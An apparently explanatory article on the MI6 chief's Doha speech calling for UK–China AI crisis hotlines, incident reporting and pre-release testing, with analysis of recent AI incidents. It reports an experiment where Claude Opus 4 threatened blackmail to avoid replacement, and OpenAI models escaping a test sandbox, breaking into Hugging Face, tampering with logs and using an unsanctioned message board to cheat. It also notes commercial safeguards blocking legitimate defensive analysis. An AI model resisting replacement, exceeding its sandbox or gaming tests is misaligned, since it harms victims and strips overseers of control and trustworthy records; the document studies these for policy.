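# The MI6 chief's call for AI crisis hotlines with China, Doha Forum, December 2026

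## Who is Blaise Metreweli, and what had happened before she spoke in Doha?

Blaise Metreweli is the chief of Britain's foreign intelligence service, the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), commonly known as MI6. On 5 December 2026 she told the Doha Forum, a yearly diplomatic conference in Qatar, that Britain and China can agree on crisis hotlines, incident reporting and testing for artificial intelligence, and on keeping humans in control of it. A crisis hotline is a communication link, not necessarily by telephone, that governments agree on in advance, with named contact points, for use when an event could escalate. Agreeing on it early means nobody has to work out whom to call during a crisis.

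### MI6 and its chief

MI6 collects secrets abroad, mostly by recruiting people who have access to them. Another agency, MI5, handles security and counterintelligence inside the United Kingdom. A third, GCHQ, intercepts communications and includes the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on defending its computers.

The head of MI6 is called the Chief, or "C", and is the only serving member of the service whom the government publicly names. Chiefs seldom make speeches. Sir John Sawers was the first to give a public one while in office, in October 2010, and the Associated Press, in *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026), still described Metreweli's appearance in Doha as a "rare public outing". Constantin (2026), in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*, counts it as her first big speech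 since her debut a year earlier. Although an intelligence chief does not make foreign policy, the speech was probably more than a personal view, because the government published the transcript under the names of both the Foreign Office and MI6.

Metreweli is a career officer and the first woman to lead MI6, according to Al-Monitor's *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026). The government announced her appointment in June 2025 and she took over that autumn, so both dates are given as the start of her tenure. Metreweli outlined her career in *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025* (2025). She studied anthropology, and later psychology and AI. She then spent nearly three decades recruiting and running agents and leading operations in war zones, with a spell at MI5 working against hostile states. Her last post before becoming chief was "Q", the head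 of technology and innovation, so she had worked on AI directly before she began warning about it.

### Two speeches, a year apart

In her December 2025 speech at MI6's London headquarters, Metreweli said her subject was human agency, meaning the choices people still have to make while technology changes the world around them. She focused on one hostile state, Russia, instead of giving the usual survey of global threats. She described AI as one of several technologies, along with biotechnology and quantum computing, that speed up every threat and every opportunity. Control over these technologies, she said, was passing from states to corporations and sometimes to individuals. She also said MI6 would use AI to add to human skills without replacing them, and that its officers would become as fluent in the programming language Python as in foreign languages.

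Metreweli devoted one sentence of her first speech to China, saying that it would be central to the century's changes and that MI6 would keep informing the government about its rise. The UK government's press release, *MI6 Chief says the “front line is everywhere” in first speech*, was harsher about China. It listed, among recent British actions, sanctions on two China-based companies for indiscriminate cyber activity against Britain and its allies. Neither text contains anything about hotlines or testing AI models before release.

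In one passage that foreshadowed what she said in Doha, Metreweli promised that MI6 would keep engaging "directly, and with respect" with states working against Britain, and would use its contacts privately to bring parties together and defuse tensions.

A year later that idea was much more central. The Doha Forum was in its 24th edition, with the theme "redefining global trust", and Qatar's rulers specialise in hosting talks between enemies. Metreweli (2026), in *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, built her argument on three connected forces: conflict, technology and trust. She said there had been more than 65 conflicts involving states in the previous year. She said hostile acts short of war were also growing, and that governments had no doctrine or settled norms for these, so they struggled to know when and how to respond. She thought this was raising the risks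 of misunderstanding, miscalculation and escalation, and that increasingly autonomous tools would make them worse.

She also spoke of the "quiet channels" through which MI6 talks to adversaries, who she said are often just as worried by the changes in the world. As head of MI6, she is about as well placed as anyone in Britain to know that, but outsiders cannot check it.

### October: MI5's new centre and the rush to patch PHP

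On 13 October 2026 MI5's director general, Sir Ken McCallum, gave his annual threat update, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* covers in detail. He said that AI was "supercharging" cybersecurity problems and that terrorists were already exploiting it to improve their ability to attack. He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre. *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reports that he described a fourfold increase in threats from hostile states, including China, Russia and Iran. Metreweli proposed hotlines with Beijing less than eight weeks later.

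MI5 also warned about AI and biological weapons, as Constantin (2026) reported in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*. The same article reports that OpenAI, one of the largest AI developers, would not give MPs on a parliamentary committee any assurance about AI systems going rogue.

The next incident involved PHP, a programming language that by one estimate runs 70% of the world's websites. On 21 October its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Attackers can study such a fix to learn what was wrong with the old version, so site owners have to install it quickly. Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before sites were repaired. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation,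 which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The episode fits Metreweli's description in Doha, quoted by Constantin, of recent weeks in which "defenders race to patch vulnerabilities discovered by AI". She expected a period of "broad, complex cyber disruption" to follow.

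### The attack on the benefits system

On Thursday 26 November the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, took its online services down after a cyberattack, but payments continued. The following Monday the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on the Liaison Committee that the attackers had used AI.

It is less clear how sure the government was of this. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) compared that day's statements. Burnham first inferred the use of AI from the speed and manner of the attack, but before he finished the answer he was "confirming" it. His office used only the word "suggested". Nobody explained whether AI had assisted human hackers or an AI agent had carried out the attack by itself, or said which agency had made the judgement. The department had found no evidence of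 lost customer data, though some of the affected systems held personal data. Some services were still offline a week after the attack.

If the government is right, this was an AI incident involving misuse. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm through misuse, malfunction or action outside human control. The PHP affair is a borderline case, because the models did what the researchers wanted and the danger came from the leak.

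The work and pensions secretary, Pat McFadden, called the attack deliberate and malicious but declined to name an attacker, saying that attribution, or working out who was responsible, would take time (Constantin, 2026, *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*). Investigators of cyberattacks rely on traces such as the code, the servers and the timing, many of which a careful attacker can fake or borrow.

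Burnham also told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November alone than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript published in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He gave no totals in that answer, and the number of reports can rise because people have started looking for such attacks. Martin notes that the NCSC itself had spoken of "a marked rise" but stressed that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that basic defences still worked.

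### The warning about losing control

Besides discussing the attack, Burnham read to the MPs from a letter dated 29 November by Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They lead the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models for serious risks. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that qualified a year ago may be ordinary now.

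De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Constantin cites figures from Anthropic, one of those companies, according to which AI took the lead in 26% of its research work in August under human supervision. The extreme form of this is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, which then helps to build its own successor. Each round could in principle go faster than the one before, until people can no longer follow or check what the systems are doing.

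De Zoete and Burnikell called it "highly uncertain" whether that will happen. With the same caveat, they believed that AI on its current course could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control it. Six days after the date on the letter, Metreweli spoke in Doha of "imminent recursive self-improvement" without that caveat, in a passage the Associated Press quotes. She may have seen more than the letter contains, but the published British assessment does not support the word "imminent".

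Burnham used the phrase "tipping point". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails that he wanted to use Britain's coming G20 presidency to persuade other countries to accept. Under these guardrails, people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the technology must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. At home, he ordered an investigation of the attack and a review of every department's cyber defences.

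The part about bad actors is harder than it sounds, because a developer can shut out a dangerous user only while it controls access to its model. When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download its trained parameters (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and run it, and the developer cannot withdraw it afterwards.

### The cryptography findings

On the day Burnham faced the committee, Anthropic published four papers on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and state secrets unreadable to outsiders. The papers presented results that an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude had found in lattice cryptography, a family of methods that should withstand quantum computers. One paper described a new attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice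 Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the American standards built on these methods, though it expected the attack to improve.

A separate set of unpublished discoveries, about cryptography now in use, caused more alarm. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), US officials urged a faster switch to newer methods but saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and Britain's cyber agency confirmed that these discoveries were distinct from the lattice papers. The Associated Press connects the Doha speech with that week's warnings from the AI industry and the National Security Agency, America's signals intelligence service, that AI could undermine the defences of everything from online banking to government secrets. On the day Metreweli spoke, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced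 that the two companies had restricted access to the findings. Her list of potentially catastrophic risks included attacks on the cryptography the global economy relies on, as well as chemical, biological and autonomous weapons.

### The King's principles

The last event before the speech was a reception at Buckingham Palace. In September, King Charles III had gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland, and asked them to keep the technology under human control. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that runs discussions on international affairs, then drafted a text confidentially with the participants and published it on 4 December (Ditchley Foundation, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026).

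Under the ten broad principles, AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and should serve people and the environment. Its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, also highlights the line that caution at the frontier is common sense. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that the text refers to "potential existential risks". The principles are not binding. Ditchley explicitly said it meant to offer values and limits against which companies and governments could judge their choices, not to prescribe a system of regulation.

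Metreweli took up this point the next day. She said the King and the prime minister both recognised that "regulation will lag the exponential development of this technology", and she concluded that developers should not wait for the law to compel them.

Ditchley's announcement of the King's principles lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the participants. It lists no Chinese company, although the foundation had brought Chinese participants into a discussion before Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023.

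## What exactly did she propose?

Metreweli, by contrast, addressed both Chinese companies and the Chinese government. She named four points on which she said Britain and China can agree, starting with crisis hotlines. She also made three requests of AI developers everywhere. Both lists include testing and human control, but either could be met without the other. Beijing could accept all four points while a company in Shanghai kept releasing models that no outsider had tested, and a company could do everything she asked without any hotline existing.

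### Talking to adversaries

Much of Metreweli's speech concerned AI, Reuters reports in The Jerusalem Post's *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI threats*, but she also spoke at length about Russia, Ukraine and Iran. She described the state of the world as "unpeace", which is neither war nor real peace and consists of sabotage, drones, assassination plots and cyberattacks. In war, she said, everyone knows they are fighting, doctrine governs how people behave, and the two sides can eventually negotiate an end. She would not give the name of real peace to a ceasefire neither side believes in or to an agreement that one side signs in order to rearm.

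She said AI makes this worse partly because technology "makes deception cheap", so that people and governments trust each other less. She expected Russia to do much more AI-driven manipulation of individuals, and mentioned a "completely fake" story that week about a call between Burnham and the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Shortly before proposing AI talks with China, she also observed that countries were walling off their own technology just as they were becoming more dependent on one another.

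Metreweli tended to pair an accusation with an offer to talk. She said Russia was escalating its operations across Europe, but that the West was not on an "inexorable path to major conflict" with it and Britain had no plan to inflict a strategic defeat on it. She accused the Iranian government of holding the Strait of Hormuz hostage, but said only a diplomatic settlement could end its conflict with the United States. She also quoted the Persian poet Rumi to Tehran, "There is a field. I'll meet you there," according to Euronews' *UK spy chief describes a new era of "unpeace"* (2026).

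In the same vein, she praised "quiet channels" with adversaries. She described a widening gap between deadlock on the surface and progress underneath, where "agents and agencies" were patiently building trust out of public view. An intelligence chief has an obvious interest in saying this, but it explains why the proposal for hotlines came from the head of a spy service, since by her account MI6 already does this kind of work.

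She said MI6 had adopted AI early, was "with the labs" and was present for debates about safety and sovereignty, which gave it an "unusual and privileged view", as the Associated Press quotes her. She argued that only a global effort could limit the risks, which led her to the subject of China.

### The four points for agreement with China

Metreweli said "We need not agree on everything", according to *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026). In one sentence, she listed four things she said the UK and China can agree on: "crisis hotlines and incident reporting, testing and evaluation", together with "a fundamental, shared understanding that humans, not algorithms, must remain in control".

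A hotline and an incident-reporting scheme are both ways to share news that something has gone wrong, but they work at different speeds. Incident reporting means telling a regulator or another government about an AI incident under agreed rules on what to report and how soon. Most reports would be routine, but together they could show that a failure that looks like a fluke in one country has also happened in several others. A hotline might go unused for years before it is needed briefly in an emergency.

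Testing and evaluation means measuring what a model can do, including anything dangerous, preferably before release and by people independent of its developer. According to Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6's chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026), a test can find a weakness before the public encounters it, while a hotline lets officials compare what they know during an incident.

Suppose a company builds a model that is very good at breaking into the software that runs power stations. Good testing would reveal this before release, and the company could hold the model back. If the testers missed it and someone used the model against a small utility in one country, other countries would learn of it from an incident report. If British power stations then began to fail in an attack that seemed to come from China, an official in London could use the hotline to ask Chinese officials what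 they knew before ministers decided how to respond.

Human control is a principle, unlike a hotline, a reporting scheme or a testing programme, which officials could set up. It is probably also the easiest item to sign, because both governments could endorse it and still disagree about whether a person controls a drone if they choose the area and software picks the target.

In the sentence Lin quotes, Metreweli uses the phrase "shared understanding" and applies it only to human control. Saying that Britain and China face a "shared threat" is a fair paraphrase of her wider argument, but it is a stronger claim, because two governments can both believe that humans should stay in charge while each regards the other's AI as the main danger.

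The four points also differ in how much they would require of the two governments. A hotline needs some officials and a secure connection, and neither side has to reveal anything until it chooses to call. Testing is much more sensitive, and the phrase could cover anything from comparing methods to letting foreign experts examine an unreleased model. Comparing methods would reveal little. But detailed results on how well a model finds flaws in a particular piece of software would help anyone planning to attack that software, so a government would be wary of sharing them with a rival. She did not say how far she hoped cooperation on testing would go.

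Europeans TODAY notes that Metreweli announced no agreement or timetable. She presented agreement as possible, saying that the two sides "can agree", but said more firmly that they can and must talk. She cited the 2023 Bletchley Park summit as a precedent for cooperation. Both countries backed a declaration on AI safety there, but it did not establish a hotline.

### A security challenge with a "valuable voice"

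Metreweli acknowledged that China poses a challenge to British security, but argued that the two countries have reason to cooperate anyway. "No nation can make this exponential tech safe alone", she said, according to the Associated Press, because a model "released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere".

She praised Chinese engineering, saying that Chinese laboratories are "at the cutting edge of open-weight development" and are spreading accessible AI across countries and industries. Lin notes that in August, the Chinese company Alibaba said people had downloaded its Qwen family of models more than 3 billion times in six months, which put it ahead of the open models from Meta and Google. The figure is Alibaba's own, and it doesn't measure the number of users, because one firm's servers may download the same model many times. Even if the true number of users is a small fraction of that figure,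 Qwen has spread too widely for a company to monitor everyone who uses it.

The compliment and the worry are both about Chinese open-weight models being available to anyone with the hardware to run them. That will remain true however much testing and caution Britain asks of American companies. The time to influence a Chinese laboratory is therefore before it releases a model, when the people with influence over it are its managers and the Chinese government.

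Metreweli needed to give Beijing a role without seeming to trust it, so she said the Chinese government has a "valuable voice" in how people manage the opportunities and risks. This is warmer than anything she said about China in her first speech, but it commits Britain to little more than listening. She did not offer China a part in any decision about British or American models, or say that MI6 would give it intelligence about them.

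### Three requests "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai"

Metreweli asked developers to let independent evaluators test the most advanced models before release. She argued that "released models cannot be recalled" and that release is "a one-way door". This is true of open-weight models, and Lin points out that a later fix does not change the copies people already have. She overstated the case when it comes to models that run only on their developer's servers, because the developer can switch them off, although it cannot undo what people did with them in the meantime.

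Some outside scrutiny of this kind already exists. In October, according to Lin, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but the company can require it to withhold some information, such as customer data and details of how the models are built. Anthropic did this voluntarily, while Metreweli wanted it from every company, including Chinese ones. It is unclear whom a Shanghai laboratory would accept as independent. AISI, Britain's own testing body, is independent of every developer but not of the British government, and an invitation from the head of MI6 is unlikely to reassure Chinese managers.

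Metreweli also said that AISI gets 0.004% of global AI spending (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief wants crisis hotlines with China and AI testing before release*). If the world spent $2 trillion on AI in a year, that share would be $80 million. The comparison is not very informative, because totals for AI spending usually include chips and data centres, which cost vastly more than testers do. To judge whether AISI has enough money, we would need to know how many models it has to test and what a thorough test costs. Still, Metreweli was asking for more independent testing, and her use of the figure suggests that she thought governments were paying for too little of it.

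She also asked developers to give defenders early access to models with serious offensive capabilities. A model that can find flaws in software helps both the people who repair the software and the people who want to break in. If the repairers get it some weeks early, they can find and fix the worst flaws before attackers have the same tool. A company can do this if it controls who uses its model. With an open-weight model, it can do so only before publishing the weights, because afterwards everyone has the same access. Europeans TODAY describes the request more loosely, as a call for more help for cyber defenders, but a head start is more useful than general help if attackers move fast.

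Deciding who counts as a defender is difficult, particularly between Britain and China. Britain's GCHQ both defends networks and intercepts communications. A Chinese developer could give its own government's security agencies early access to a powerful hacking model and sincerely say it was doing what Metreweli asked, though MI6 would presumably object.

Lastly, she asked developers to keep a human at the decision point as AI systems gain autonomy. News organisations paraphrased this in ways that would lead to rather different rules. The Associated Press reported that she urged developers to keep humans involved in all key decisions. Europeans TODAY reported her as saying that people, not software, should be accountable for high-stakes decisions. A company could satisfy the second version by naming a responsible manager who never looks at what the system is doing.

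Even a person who does look may not be enough. Lin reports that Metreweli herself feared human overseers might fall behind the AI in their charge, and an official who has to approve a thousand actions an hour will end up approving all of them. The AI may also try to manipulate the person overseeing it. Lin recalls a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave the model Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that an engineer was planning to replace it and was having an affair. In most runs, the model threatened to expose the affair if he went ahead. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave blackmail as a last resort, so the result shows that a model can try to coerce the person making a decision, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

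Metreweli proposed no penalties for failing to meet her three requests. She spoke instead of an "adaptive moral framework", presumably one that people can revise as the technology changes. She also said Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a global agreement on "AI for Good".

### What she left open

That G20 plan makes it harder to tell who the parties to a hotline would be. Lin and Europeans TODAY both describe them as the two countries, Britain and China. This is the most natural reading, because Metreweli had just been discussing the challenge that China poses to Britain. Constantin writes only of "crisis hotlines with China", which could also include the United States and other Western allies. Metreweli's own word was "we", which she sometimes used very broadly. Lin quotes her as saying that China has a voice in how "we all" manage AI, although Reuters quotes the same sentence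 without "all".

Metreweli did not choose which countries would share a hotline with China, and the choice makes a practical difference. A line between London and Beijing would connect a country with a respected testing institute to a country with some of the most widely used open-weight models. But if an American company's model caused the incident, British officials might have little to tell Beijing until Washington had told them. A line between China and a group of Western countries would include more of the people with information about the incident, but those countries would have to agree on what to say during an emergency. China also belongs to the G20, so the four points could become part of a much larger agreement.

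She also didn't say who would answer the calls. A diplomat can speak for the government but may not know what a model's weights are. A military officer would be the right person if an autonomous weapon had misfired, but hearing from one about a chatbot fault could cause some alarm. AISI's staff understand the models but have no authority to make promises to a foreign state. She used the plural, "hotlines", so perhaps she imagined several lines, with a different kind of official on each.

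She also did not say what would justify a call. The attack on the benefits system shows how hard this is to settle, because the government had not yet attributed it to anyone. If Britain had had an AI hotline to Beijing that week, an official might have used it to ask for help tracing the attack, and the Chinese official who answered might well have taken the request as an accusation. But a rule allowing calls only after attribution would stop the two sides from using the hotline when they knew least about the attack.

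Her remarks about quiet channels suggest that the line could also run between intelligence services. Spies can talk without their governments admitting it, which helps when talking publicly would look weak. Such a channel is less useful if news has to reach a power company or an AI laboratory within the hour, because an intelligence service may be reluctant to reveal its source. MI6 may already talk to its Chinese counterparts about AI this way, but Metreweli did not say which adversaries its quiet channels reach.

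## Why might an AI crisis call for a hotline?

In rough outline, Metreweli argued that a model released by a company in one country can do harm in any other, and that nobody can undo the release. She also argued that models may gain new abilities faster than people learn to oversee them. She concluded that Britain and China need to talk about AI because no state can deal with these problems alone.

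This is a good argument for cooperating with China, but much of it supports testing models rather than setting up a hotline. If release is a "one-way door", it makes sense to learn what a model can do before release, because a phone call afterwards can't undo it. The worry about oversight is also a reason for testing, since a hotline wouldn't help officials understand a model any better.

Her claim that "a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere" supports both measures. If she is right, Britain has reason to care how carefully a laboratory in Hangzhou tests its models, and to want early news when one of them causes trouble. The conclusion that no nation can make AI safe alone doesn't show that a hotline is needed, because governments could act on it by agreeing on common tests or limits on what companies may release, without setting up a hotline.

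Two governments can face the same risk and still not cooperate. Suppose an AI finds a flaw in software that both Britain and China use. Both countries would be safer if the software's makers fixed the flaw, but each country's intelligence agencies might prefer to exploit it first.

Metreweli gave a better reason for a hotline earlier in the speech. She said that hostile acts short of war raise the risk of misunderstanding and that autonomous tools add to the danger. Testing can't do much to reduce that risk. Once an attack has begun and ministers are guessing who ordered it, they need to know what the other government did and didn't do, and that government may be the only one that can tell them.

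### Is recursive self-improvement "imminent"?

Metreweli's worry about oversight rests partly on her claim that recursive self-improvement is imminent. A few days earlier, AISI's leaders had called that "highly uncertain". People use "recursive self-improvement" both loosely and strictly, and how well the evidence supports her claim depends a lot on which sense she meant.

Loosely, it means that AI helps to build its successors, and Anthropic's figures on its own research show that this has begun. Strictly, it means that each generation arrives faster than the one before because of that help. AISI's leaders saw evidence that AI was speeding up development, but that doesn't show the speed-up will sustain itself. If research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, a laboratory might need more and more help from AI just to keep a steady pace.

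Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, shares her fear that AI will start improving its successors before anyone knows how to keep them under control, Lin reports. Hubinger put the chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years at more than one in ten, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for making a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, act as people intend. His odds are a personal estimate and don't show how soon self-improvement in the strict sense will begin.

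"Imminent" may prove right, but Metreweli stated as settled something that AISI's leaders had left open. Her case for preparing didn't require that certainty, because a government that waits until it is sure such a change is close might have little time left to prepare.

A hotline is less clearly the right preparation for AI that rapidly improves itself. A government might learn that AI at one of its own laboratories was improving itself faster than the staff could follow. To report this to a rival, it would have to admit either that it was about to pull far ahead or that it was losing control. The rival might then race to catch up or try to sabotage the laboratory, so most governments would probably keep quiet. Outside testers working in the laboratory could notice the change even if nobody reported it, so fast self-improvement strengthens the case for testing more than the case for a hotline.

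### A dangerous model that people have already downloaded

A hotline might seem more useful after a dangerous model has been released. British testers might discover, for example, that a Chinese open-weight model released a month earlier is very good at breaking into a common type of server. An official in London could call Beijing and ask the developer to stop offering the download and to hold back the next version. The two countries could also agree to keep the finding secret until the makers of the server software had fixed it.

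The call wouldn't affect copies that people already had, and as Lin notes, neither would a later fix. Many of the people to worry about would be criminals, who don't answer to either government. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, describes one such group, which Google reported in May was preparing to attack many targets through a previously unknown software flaw. Google was highly confident that the group had developed the attack with help from AI.

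An ordinary incident report would also usually be fast enough, because repairing software and persuading a company to withdraw a model take days or weeks. A hotline call would make sense only if somebody were already using the model to attack hospitals or power stations.

Britain would also have to consider whether it wanted the model gone, because defenders use open-weight models too. In July 2026 somebody broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose website people use to share AI models and data. *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (Axios, 2026) describes how the company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. To analyse an attack, investigators have to show the model real attack code, and the safeguards could not distinguish them from the attackers. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight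 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers. Fortune (2026) reported that one of the models whose safeguards had blocked the work came from a leading American laboratory.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Metreweli also warned that AI might speed up access to chemical and biological weapons, Constantin reports. If a developer noticed that a user in the other country seemed to be trying to make a nerve agent, a call could help prevent an attack by letting the police there look for him. But this works only when the model runs on the developer's servers, where staff can see what people ask. If the user had downloaded an open-weight model, no developer would see his questions, and there might be nobody to raise the alarm.

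After an attack, an AI hotline would probably add less. Doctors facing an unfamiliar disease need to know what it is and how it spreads, and it hardly matters to them whether a chatbot helped design it. Governments also have older channels for sharing news of an outbreak. The International Health Regulations require Britain and China to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak as a possible international emergency.

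A hotline could help if one government began to suspect the other of an attack. Investigators have often reasoned that a sophisticated weapon must come from a state, because nobody else had the people and laboratories to make one. If AI puts such weapons within reach of small groups, that inference no longer holds. A government that still relied on it might blame another state for something a few private citizens had done. A prompt call would give the accused government a chance to deny responsibility before anyone retaliated.

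### The break-in at Hugging Face

The same mistake is easier to make with cyberattacks, and the break-in at Hugging Face shows how it could happen. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion. Agents are AI models that work through long tasks on a computer without a person directing each action. These had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. It didn't know which model the attackers had used, or even whether they had tricked a commercial model or used an open-weight one.

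On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could attack computer systems, and had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability. The models got out of their isolated test environment, then broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold solutions to the test. OpenAI had not intended any of this, and said the models had gone to extreme lengths to achieve a narrow goal.

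Testing before release would not have prevented this incident, because it happened during a test. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Metreweli spoke of the risks from released models, but an unreleased model can evidently attack a company too. Better containment would have helped, and a quick way for the victim and the developer to find each other might have helped too.

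Hugging Face and OpenAI needed a hotline because each saw only part of the event. Hugging Face saw an attack by unknown agents, which might have belonged to a criminal gang or a foreign government. OpenAI, once it noticed, saw AI acting outside its developer's control. OpenAI's later technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side only on 19 July, and told Hugging Face on 20 July, about a week after the attack ended, that the two were probably connected. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* also describes this gap between the discovery of the break-in and the discovery of its source.

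Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American, and they sorted the matter out between themselves.

### If the target had been Chinese

Suppose the agents had broken into a similar Chinese website instead. By 16 July, officials in Beijing would have known that a large group of AI agents had attacked a Chinese technology company with unusual skill. Many would have suspected the United States government. Tracing the attack to OpenAI's computers might not have changed their minds, since they could easily believe that an American AI company was working for American spies.

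In July the two countries had no dedicated line for such a conversation. American officials announced plans for one only before the presidents' summit that September (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). If the line had existed and Beijing had used it on 16 July, the American who answered would have asked the intelligence agencies and the military, and could then have said truthfully that the government had ordered no such attack.

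If the official had added that no American was responsible, the claim would have been sincere but false, and OpenAI's announcement five days later would have made it look like a lie. It would have been safer to say that the government had not ordered the attack and would ask the AI companies whether they knew anything.

That question might have been the most valuable result of the call. OpenAI already had records of what its agents had done but had not yet connected them with the break-in. A description of the attack and a list of times would have given its staff something to search for. They might have found the answer some days earlier, but this is uncertain, because Hugging Face's public announcement on 16 July was available to them too. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

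Then Washington would have had to explain that an American company's AI had escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese company in order to cheat. This would have been true, but it would have sounded strange, and a government that had ordered the attack might invent the same story.

The details also changed as OpenAI investigated. Its first announcement described the more capable model as "pre-release". A week later, OpenAI said this was an internal prototype never intended for the public, and disclosed that the models had used accounts on four other services during the incident. Such corrections are normal and arguably a sign of honesty, but in a crisis, a suspicious official in Beijing could have taken each one as proof that the Americans were hiding something.

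An independent investigation would have helped in a crisis, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, more than six weeks after the break-in and too late to settle one. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. Beijing might not have trusted them anyway, because they relied on an American company for access and OpenAI could redact parts of what they wrote.

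About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board during the period of the incident, and some tried to tamper with logs to cheat on the test, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research. A government could therefore hand over a log in good faith without knowing whether the AI had altered it.

METR acknowledges that a full investigation of an incident like this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. During an international crisis, Beijing would first want to know which models were involved, what the people running them had asked them to do, and whether the attack had stopped. An explanation of why the models had learned to behave this way could come later.

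The hotline would have been for the days after the break-in, while people in Beijing were deciding how to respond. It would not have stopped the break-in, because the agents did most of it over a weekend, faster than any official could have arranged a call.

### How much a denial is worth

Whether a call would change their decision depends on what they heard. A denial alone would change very little. Suppose AI agents attack a British power company, and British officials think it 30% likely that the Chinese government ordered the attack. They call Beijing, which denies it. Suppose also that an innocent government would always deny it, while a guilty one would deny it 95% of the time and otherwise admit it, perhaps as a threat.

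If the Chinese government had ordered 300 out of 1,000 attacks like this one and had nothing to do with the other 700, British officials would hear a denial in all 700 of the innocent cases and in 285 of the guilty ones, or 985 in total. The Chinese government would be guilty in 285 of those 985 cases, or about 29%. The call would therefore be almost useless, since it would lower the officials' suspicion only from 30% to 29%.

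Now suppose that Beijing sends evidence that the attack came from somewhere else or was an accident. Assume that an innocent government can find convincing evidence 60% of the time, and a guilty one can fake it 10% of the time. In the same 1,000 attacks, British officials would receive convincing evidence in 420 innocent cases and 30 guilty ones. The probability that China is guilty would therefore fall from 30% to 30 in 450, or about 7%. If ministers would retaliate whenever they thought China's guilt more than 20% likely, they would hold back after receiving the evidence but not after the denial alone.

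A hotline therefore has to carry evidence as well as assurances. The evidence is valuable only because it is hard to fake. If a guilty government could fake it half the time, perhaps with the help of AI, receiving it would lower the officials' estimate only to about 26%. Metreweli's remark that technology "makes deception cheap" is a reason for a hotline, but it also implies that evidence sent over one would be less convincing.

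In the Hugging Face case, the agents' own records would have been good evidence of where the attack came from. The victim had kept a detailed log and had not published much of it, so OpenAI could hardly have made up records with matching times and actions. But a match would prove only that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack, which would not reassure anyone who thought OpenAI was following orders. To show that it was an accident, the Americans would also have needed to share the instructions the agents had received, preferably in a form that showed nobody had written them afterwards. The agents had also attacked OpenAI's own research systems, which would have helped the Americans' case because a government planning an attack on China would have little reason to do that. The two sides would also have to work out, before a crisis, how to share this material without revealing how to repeat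 the attack.

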